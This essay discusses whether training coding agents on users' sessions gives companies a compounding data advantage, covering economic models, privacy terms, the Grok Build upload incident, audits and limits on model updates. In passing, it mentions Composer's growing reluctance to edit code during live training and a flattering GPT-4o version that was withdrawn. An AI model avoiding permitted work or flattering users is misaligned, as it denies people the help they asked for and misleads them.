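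The kind of data also matters. In *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2018) found that a longer sales history improved a retailer's forecast for a product, with diminishing returns, but adding more products to a category hardly helped. The forecasts also improved over time in ways that neither kind of data explained, probably because the company's models and technology got better.

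In *The Editor and the Algorithm* (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2021), a German news site randomly showed visitors either an editor's choice of articles or an order partly chosen by an algorithm. The algorithm increased clicks on the first article it could choose by about 4% on average, and by 18.5% for readers with 50 previous visits, but each further visit soon added less. Having more users helped only readers whose tastes were close to the average. By analogy, training an agent on data from a million web developers might improve its work on medical device software very little.

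A programming mistake on the news site then cut off the algorithm's supply of new personal data for a week. The algorithm did worse than the human editor that week, although it still had all the old data. News goes out of date much faster than code, but developers' tools and habits change too. If fresh data is worth much more than old data, a company's advantage depends on its current users, and it will lose that advantage if they leave, even if it has stored years of their sessions.

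Language models differ from these products in ways that could raise or lower the returns. A search engine's results for a query improve largely from past uses of that query, whereas a single correction can improve a language model on thousands of related tasks. Each example is therefore more valuable, but the model also needs fewer of them. Users also give coding agents harder work as the agents improve, so new sessions may keep teaching the model things that old ones could not. This is probably the best argument that returns will fall more slowly in coding than in search, but it applies to every company whose agent improves, including those with fewer users.

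### How competition can magnify a small advantage

Even if extra data adds little to a model, it could decide which company wins the market. Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, model an incumbent and an entrant that both improve their products by learning from customers. Each product has a basic value $s$, plus a value $f(N)$ that depends on how many periods of customer data the company has. For a coding agent, $s$ would mainly reflect the base model and simulated training. The entrant wins if

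$$s_E - s_I \ge L_I - L_E, \qquad L = (1-\delta)\sum_{j=0}^{\infty}\delta^j f(N+j)$$

where $E$ is the entrant, $I$ is the incumbent and $\delta$, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on each period relative to the one before. $L$ is a weighted average of what the company's data is worth now and what it would be worth later if the company won every period.

Suppose each period of data adds 1 point of value, up to a maximum of 10, and $\delta = 0.9$. An incumbent that has reached the maximum has $L = 10$. An entrant with no data has $L \approx 5.9$, so to win it needs a basic product that is about 4.1 points better. That is enough despite starting 10 points behind on data, because the entrant expects to catch up and can afford to sell below cost until it does. If the entrant's model gets twice as much value from the same data, up to a maximum of 20, its $L$ rises to about 11.7, and it wins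 even if the basic products are equally good.

In this model the company that wins one period also wins the next, so its advantage compounds, but only until it has learned all it can. Hagiu and Wright also consider a curve on which data is useless below some minimum, then helps a lot, and finally stops helping. Musk's remark that only a few companies have enough coding data implies a minimum of this kind. If neither company has reached the minimum, a technique that lowers it for both favours the one with more data. Once both are past it, a technique that lets them reach the maximum sooner helps the one behind.

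If a product improves while people are using it, its value to a new customer depends partly on how many others will choose it. Hagiu and Wright find that the incumbent can then win too often, because customers expect it to win. A business that signs a year's contract for an agent with a new checkpoint every few hours has to guess how many others will choose it. If the product instead learns separately from each customer, as a version of Composer for one organisation would, switching becomes harder the more a customer uses it. That can keep existing customers but gives new ones no reason to join.

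Hagiu and Wright call the belief in an unbeatable data advantage "usually wrong" in a magazine article summarised by Boston University's *When Data Can Give You a Competitive Edge*. One reason, according to Hagiu (2024) in *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, is that strong loops need clear signals and fully automatic learning, as in Google Maps, and both are rare. Another is that competitors can catch up by buying data, which is easier than winning users, or by using public datasets and open models. He makes an exception for companies with unique customer data, which Cursor's supporters believe it has.

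The strongest theoretical case on the other side comes from research on learning by trial and error. *The Perils of Exploration under Competition* (2019) simulates companies that compete for users while trying different options to learn which are good. Even a small head start in data led to a large difference in market share. A slightly worse company attracted fewer users, so it learned more slowly and fell further behind. *Competing Bandits* (2020) makes the same point and argues that economists who expect diminishing returns to weaken this loop studied companies learning in isolation.

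These results concern market share, which can grow enormously while the model improves only a little. In the simulations, a better learning algorithm also won if enough users chose a company at random, since even the weaker company then had some data to learn from. Developers who try several agents, or whose employers choose for them, might have a similar effect. For language models, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) judged the advantage from user data to be fairly minor compared with the economies of scale in producing the models. The paper appeared before anyone had published results from training a coding agent on live users, but the small gains from Composer give little reason to reverse that judgment.

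### When tasks take hours

As agents take on longer tasks, a company will need more users to collect the same number of reactions. But Jackson and colleagues expect the rarer feedback to be clearer.

This can make up for much of the loss. Suppose users now react every ten minutes and their reactions correctly identify good or bad work 60% of the time. Later they react every four hours but are right 90% of the time. The company gets 24 times fewer reactions. However, the number of reactions it needs is proportional to $1/(2q-1)^2$, where $q$ is the share that are right, so each of the later reactions is worth 16 of the earlier ones. In total it would receive about two thirds as much information per hour of work. (If each developer supervised several agents at once, it might receive more than before.)

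That calculation is about whether the work as a whole was good. It is much harder to determine which of the agent's actions made it good or bad, which researchers call the credit assignment problem. For example, a user might report that customers are getting two confirmation emails, when the cause was a choice the agent made three hours earlier in a different file. Suppose 100 decisions contribute independently and about equally to a result. Learning the effect of one decision from the final verdict then takes about 100 times as many sessions as learning it from direct judgements of that decision, because the other 99 add noise.

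Echo's method would also need major changes. It relies on the code around a gap staying the same while the developer fills it, but an agent may rewrite that code several times in one session. Dong and colleagues want to extend the method to work that takes days or weeks, but they say that finding which suggestion led to the final code is a major challenge. By then, several people and agents may have edited the same lines.

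Longer tasks therefore favour large products in one respect, because a small company may no longer get enough user verdicts to learn from. But they also make other sources of feedback more attractive. Automatic tests can check each stage of a long task, and Cursor's inserted hints can correct a single mistake without waiting for the user. If companies rely on these for most feedback within a task, users will mainly supply the verdict at the end, and having more users will affect less of the training.

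### Ability as opposed to acceptance

The results from Tab, Echo and Composer all measure how users react. Higher acceptance can come from better code, but also from better timing, shorter suggestions or less annoying habits. Jackson and colleagues chart Composer's training score over successive checkpoints, but that score reflects the reward that training is meant to raise. More convincing evidence would be an agent completing tasks after live training that it could not complete before.

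Cursor already runs each new checkpoint through CursorBench, so it could test whether more users produce larger gains with little extra work. If it trained copies of the same checkpoint on 1%, 10% and 100% of a cycle's sessions, the scores would show how much the extra users added. One benchmark run is too noisy to reveal a tiny gain, so Cursor would have to repeat the comparison over many cycles. It could then also see whether the gain per cycle rose as its user base grew, as compounding would require.

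*Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) comes closer to measuring ability, though it studies a different kind of agent, one that recommends products. Reinforcement learning on purchases improved the agent's recommendations, and training on what users asked it to change during a conversation improved its replies. Combining the two gave the best overall results. Both methods did much better than supervised fine-tuning, and learning from feedback was more effective than only having the agent correct itself during the conversation.

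This experiment compared training methods rather than numbers of users. Choosing a product that somebody then buys is a skill, and a purchase is better evidence of the outcome than a click on "accept", but a shopping agent can learn what people like without getting better at long chains of reasoning. A purchase also provides quick and fairly clear feedback, which coding agents will get less of as their tasks get longer.

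For coding, Li and colleagues' experiment with simulated users provides indirect evidence, since it measured solved problems. But real sessions raised the smaller model's average score by only 2 points. A company with millions of private sessions might see a larger gain.

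## Who may train on a working session

Individual users can usually refuse to let a coding company train on their sessions, and most companies exclude business customers unless those customers opt in. These rules limit how much of its users' data a company can train on. They might also restrict some of the learning that a compute limit does not cover.

### The terms for individuals and businesses

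Two large companies have opened individual accounts to training since the summer of 2025. In August 2025, Anthropic asked users of its Free, Pro and Max plans whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions, including those in Claude Code. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* gave existing users until 8 October to decide, after which they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. AI News relayed TechCrunch's concern that the design of the request nudged people towards sharing.

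GitHub's policy of April 2026, by contrast, allows training on individual Copilot subscribers' data unless they object. GitHub had previously ruled out training on data from any plan, as a developer noted in Classmethod's *I checked the settings since interaction data from GitHub Copilot Free/Pro/Pro+* (2026). Students and teachers with free Pro accounts are exempt, according to heise's *Only with opt-out*.

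| Product | Individual accounts | Business accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor (June 2026) | The user chooses; Privacy Mode rules out training | Privacy Mode is on by default |
| Claude Code | The user has to choose, and can change the setting later | No training unless the customer agrees or sends feedback |
| Codex | Training, unless the user switches it off | No training by default |
| GitHub Copilot | Training, unless the user opts out | No training |
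| Grok Build (July 2026) | The company keeps no coding data by default | The company keeps nothing from teams with zero data retention |

(Codex follows the settings of the user's ChatGPT account. Grok Build here means xAI's own command-line agent, which had that name before Cursor took it in November.)

Cursor may store and train on code, prompts and editor actions if a user has turned Privacy Mode off, according to its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*. Free and Pro users have to choose a setting themselves, according to guidance from Defra, the UK's environment department. The guidance rules out the more permissive setting for government work. For teams, Privacy Mode is on by default. Administrators can stop members from turning it off, according to Cursor's *Privacy and data*. The version of the overview used here dates from two months before SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor.

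None of the five companies appears to have published the share of users who refuse, so outsiders can't tell whether GitHub's default enrolls most of its individual subscribers or only those who never look at their settings.

Refusing also has limits. GitHub stops collecting data when a user opts out, but the opt-out does not cover earlier sessions. GitHub does not train on the stored contents of private repositories, but it may train on any part of them that Copilot processes while a user is working. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company may use conversations it has flagged for safety review to train models for its safety team, even if the user refused.

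Feedback is another exception. In August 2025, just before the new terms, Anthropic kept feedback on Claude Code for 30 days and promised not to train generative models on it. It now keeps such feedback for five years. If an employee of a business customer reports a bad answer, Anthropic may train on the session, which it would otherwise exclude.

### How long companies keep sessions

Anthropic keeps consumer sessions for up to five years if the user allows training and for 30 days otherwise. Five years is long enough to train many generations of models on the same session. A 30-day limit would hardly restrict online reinforcement learning, because Cursor could complete 144 of its five-hour cycles in that time. Storage limits therefore mainly affect supervised training on old sessions.

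Agreements to keep no user data can also conflict with safety work. From 9 June 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires the company to keep prompts and outputs from its most capable class of models for 30 days, on every platform that offers them, so staff can look for misuse. Businesses that previously had such an agreement with Anthropic can't have one for these models.

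A company can also launch a product before publishing data terms for it. On 17 August, three days after the SpaceX purchase closed, Cursor launched a code hosting service called Origin. Constantin (2026) reported in *Cursor Origin is on by default, and its data terms are missing* that the service was on by default for paid plans and that Cursor had published no data terms for it. Hosting could show Cursor what happens to code in the months after a user accepts it, which its editor records don't show. The missing terms would have to state whether Cursor may train on that history.

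### What companies lose without business data

Excluding businesses removes much of the private professional work that the case for a lasting data advantage depends on. If Cursor followed its terms, the trillions of tokens it contributed to Grok 4.5 came from accounts without Privacy Mode, and few of those accounts would belong to large companies.

Losing variety in the training data matters more than losing volume. Suppose businesses account for 60% of sessions, all of them excluded from training, and 30% of individuals opt out. The company can then train on 28% of its sessions ($0.4 \times 0.7$), which makes the random error in each update about 1.9 times as large. It can correct this by collecting data for about 3.6 times as long. But if only students and freelancers share their sessions, the data won't include a bank's programmers maintaining a 20-year-old payment system, however long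 the company collects it.

Some professional work still ends up in training data because people use personal accounts for their jobs. Employers try to prevent this. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* bars staff from using personal Copilot plans on university code unless they have turned training off and obtained written approval. GitHub also excludes enterprise-owned repositories from training.

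A company can also look for businesses that agree to let it train on their sessions. Anthropic's *Data usage* describes a partner programme in which an organisation's administrator can opt in to training. GitHub trained on sessions from Microsoft's employees before it used the public's, and reports that acceptance rates rose in several programming languages. Microsoft's workforce is large enough to supply plenty of professional sessions, but a startup would have to pay customers for theirs, perhaps with a discount.

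### What metrics alone can teach

Companies still measure how customers use a product when they are not allowed to train on the sessions. Claude Code sends Anthropic data on speed, reliability and patterns of use, without code or file paths. Its short survey on how a session is going records only the rating. If the user then agrees to share the transcript, Anthropic keeps it for up to six months but is still not allowed to train on it. In this case, a user's opinion can help Anthropic evaluate a model but cannot serve as a training reward.

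Metrics of this kind are enough for an A/B test but not for reinforcement learning, because computing the policy gradient requires the situation $s$ and the action $a$ as well as the reward. A rating without the session gives the company a value for $R(s,a)$ but no text on which to calculate $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$.

A company could still use business customers' reactions to choose between checkpoints. Each choice between two checkpoints provides at most one bit of information, so one choice per five-hour cycle provides at most 1,752 bits a year. The earlier estimate for Composer assumed 50,000 judgements in a single cycle. Metrics can be more useful for finding problems. If tool calls suddenly fail more often on one operating system, for example, engineers can write simulated tasks for that system without reading any customer's code.

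A promise not to store sessions does not prevent a company from training on them. In principle, the company could hold a session in memory until the user reacts, calculate the update to the model's weights and then delete the text. Cursor's Privacy Mode would forbid this because it rules out training on sessions.

### When a rival's model wrote the code

Many Cursor sessions contain code written by models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. OpenAI's standard terms forbid customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, and Anthropic's commercial terms forbid them from using its services to train competing models. On a plain reading, these terms bar a company that makes an editor from training its own coding agent on what Claude or GPT wrote, even if the user owns the resulting code and has agreed to share it.

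Standard terms alone do not determine what Cursor may do, however, because large customers negotiate their own. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* mentions a custom agreement whose contents are private. That agreement may have allowed some uses of these sessions or banned them more explicitly.

OpenAI announced on 28 August 2026 that it would end this agreement and that Cursor would not get its future models. It proposed 12 November as the cut-off date. OpenAI said it "cannot be confident" that SpaceX will respect the terms, given its experience with Musk's companies, including Musk's admission under oath about xAI's training on OpenAI's outputs. It did not accuse Cursor of breaking the terms. The agreement gave OpenAI only a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership.

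An editor could try to comply with such a ban by training its model to predict only the user's own words and code. In supervised fine-tuning, the rival's text would stay in the request $x$ but be left out of the answer $y$. This would exclude a lot of material, since agents write most of the text in a session and much of the code that users keep. The rival's output would also still be in the training data, and a ban on using that output to develop a model might well cover this use.

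A ban on training on rivals' outputs mainly affects stored sessions, the kind of user data that went into Grok 4.5. Composer's live training largely avoids the problem because it learns from users' reactions to Composer's own actions. The ban is also hard to enforce because OpenAI cannot see what Cursor trains on, and OpenAI's remedy was to withdraw its models.

With that remedy, Cursor could lose users as well as data, because developers who prefer OpenAI's models may move to another editor. Cursor may also share data with model suppliers. If Privacy Mode is off and a user selects a supplier's model, Cursor may send that supplier prompts and limited telemetry, unless the account was created before 15 October 2025. Sessions in a shared product are therefore less exclusive than the argument about a growing data advantage assumes.

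### The Grok Build uploads

In July 2026 a researcher showed that xAI's coding tool, Grok Build, could collect far more than its users expected. *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI* (cereblab, 2026) describes intercepting the traffic between version 0.2.93 of the tool and xAI's servers. The researcher put a file with a unique marker into a software project, then told the agent to reply "OK" and not to open any files. Grok Build still uploaded the whole project, including its change history. The researcher unpacked the upload and found the marker. A test on a second project had the same result.

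The tool uploaded files regardless of what the model needed. In a test with 12 GB of random files, the tool sent 5.1 GiB to storage before the researcher stopped recording, while the model received only 192 KB. When the agent did read a file of invented passwords in another test, the tool sent the passwords unmasked. Turning off the setting "Improve the model" did not stop the uploads.

cereblab lists training on the data among the things that the tests did not prove. Intercepting traffic shows what leaves a user's computer, but not what the company does with it afterwards. The researcher also did not test whether the tool uploaded files that a project tells Git to ignore, which is where developers usually keep real passwords. But a project's history can contain passwords that developers have since deleted, and xAI had marketed the tool as not transmitting code, according to The Next Web's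 *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI’s cloud*.

The Hacker News (2026) reported that the uploads stopped on 13 July and that the researcher found none in six further tests. In the researcher's comparison, Claude Code and Codex did not upload whole projects, though they do send the files they open. *Grok Build Uploaded Repos on a No-Read Prompt* (2026), an article on the machine-run site The Stochastic Parrot, reports a similar result from nine runs of Claude Code, Codex and Gemini's tool in October, all with the same prompt on one computer.

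Musk promised that all user data uploaded until then would be "completely and utterly deleted" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*). The company said that it had turned off default retention on 12 July and was deleting the coding data it had kept. It also published the tool's code, in which Willison found remnants of the upload function that seemed to be disabled.

Nobody outside the company could verify the deletion at the time, according to CBINEWS's *Grok Build被曝上传完整代码仓库至云端，xAI紧急修复但隐私争议未消* (2026), which also reports that Musk asked users to keep sharing some data to help with debugging. The company had also recommended a privacy command, but cereblab found that this controls what the company keeps, not what the tool sends. The company had stopped the uploads with a switch on its own servers, so it could presumably turn them on again without asking users to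 install anything.

### The inquiry at Cursor

The second dispute concerns data that Cursor may have passed to SpaceX. In October, The Information ran an article titled *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training*. Cursor was developing Grok Bot, a personal AI agent, for SpaceX's AI unit while the purchase was under way. In the weeks before the August launch, Cursor engineers found what The Information calls a "potential problem".

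The inquiry does not establish that confidential data reached SpaceX or that SpaceX trained on it. But the case shows why the timing of a merger matters. Until 14 August, Cursor and SpaceX were separate companies with an agreement to share datasets, and customers had given permission to Cursor. Once SpaceX owned Cursor, it could argue that phrases such as "our models" in Cursor's terms included Grok. GitHub's terms avoid this ambiguity by naming its affiliates, including Microsoft, and applying a user's opt-out to them too.

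### Consent and purpose limits

A consent rule would apply when a company collects data, before anyone knows how much the data will improve a model, so it could help address companies stockpiling sessions during a pause in AI development. It would also cover small, valuable datasets that take almost no compute to train on.

EU data protection law sometimes allows training without consent, however. In GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), the company cites its "legitimate interest" in developing AI as its basis for training on European users' data. That basis allows training unless users' rights outweigh the interest, and users can object. EU law also limits the reuse of personal data for purposes incompatible with the one it was collected for. A developer who in 2025 let Cursor use their data to improve its editor could argue that training a general model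 for SpaceX is a different purpose.

The main weakness of data protection law as a means of control is that it protects people but does not limit what models can do. It covers personal data, such as a name in a comment or a record of one person's habits, but much of a codebase contains none. Businesses protect their code mainly through contracts and trade secret law. If they all agreed to training in return for a lower price, data protection law would do little to stop it.

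Even a strict consent rule might leave companies with enough data. By the earlier estimate, 100 active developers could supply a training set like Tencent's in about six months, so a company with 10,000 users would need only 1% of them to agree. The rule would limit data on rare cases and sensitive work much more than the total amount of data. It would also favour companies with large workforces.

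Withdrawing consent is especially awkward with online reinforcement learning. If a user objects after 30 days, the company has already trained up to 144 checkpoints on top of the first one that learned from that user's sessions. It could delete the sessions and go back to the earlier weights, but it could not simply repeat the later training without them, because other users were reacting to checkpoints that the deleted sessions had helped to shape. A model strictly free of the sessions' influence would need new reactions. One user's influence is probably too small to justify that, but a regulator might demand it after a large unauthorised collection. There is a US precedent from 2021, when the Federal Trade Commission required the photo app company Everalbum to delete models it had built from users' photos.

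### Audits and disclosure

The Grok Build case shows why outside tests are useful and why auditors are also needed inside the company. A researcher with one computer found the uploads, but only somebody with access to the servers could check the deletion or the training records. An auditor could take a random sample of training examples and ask the company to show that each account had allowed training on the day of the session. If 3,000 examples contain no violation, the auditor can be 95% confident that less than about 0.1% of all the examples are violations. In a Composer cycle of 50,000 sessions, up to about 50 could still be unauthorised.

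Auditors could also plant unique text in accounts that have refused training and later test whether the model assigns that text an unusually high probability. This test works best for supervised training. It would often miss reinforcement learning on a user's reactions, because those updates change the probability of the agent's actions, not the user's text.

The main argument against such audits is that auditors would see confidential code, which customers may dislike as much as the training. Audits also check whether a company had permission, not whether the resulting model is dangerous. A company could pass every audit and still make a large, unexpected advance with data that users willingly shared.

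Disclosure is less burdensome and could help with that second problem. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission's template asks whether they used data from users' interactions. More useful than a yes or no would be how many sessions a company used, which models had written the code, and how the company's model compares with one trained without the sessions. With that comparison, a regulator could lower a compute limit when user data made training more effective.

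Companies will reasonably object that these details could show competitors which data is worth collecting. They could give the comparison to the regulator confidentially. The results would still be hard to verify, because a company could hide the value of its user data by choosing benchmarks on which the data makes little difference.

### Limits on how often a live model may change

Limiting how often a company may release model updates would directly slow online reinforcement learning. A company allowed one checkpoint a week could take only 52 on-policy steps a year, compared with 1,752 at Cursor's fastest pace. Neither a compute limit nor a consent rule would cap the number of steps. The limit would also give testers time to find habits that develop gradually, such as Composer's growing reluctance to edit code.

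Companies could soften the effect by taking bigger steps. With 34 times as much data for each step, the random error in an update would be about a sixth as large, so a bigger step would be safer. But having fewer updates might also make each one riskier, because of the overshooting that Jackson and colleagues warn about. A company could also test several checkpoints at once on different groups of users, unless the limit counted every version. The limit wouldn't affect training on stored sessions or simulated tasks.

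Slower releases would also delay fixes. Under a weekly limit, Composer might have kept avoiding edits for several more days. A workable rule would at least have to let companies restore an older checkpoint immediately, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o.
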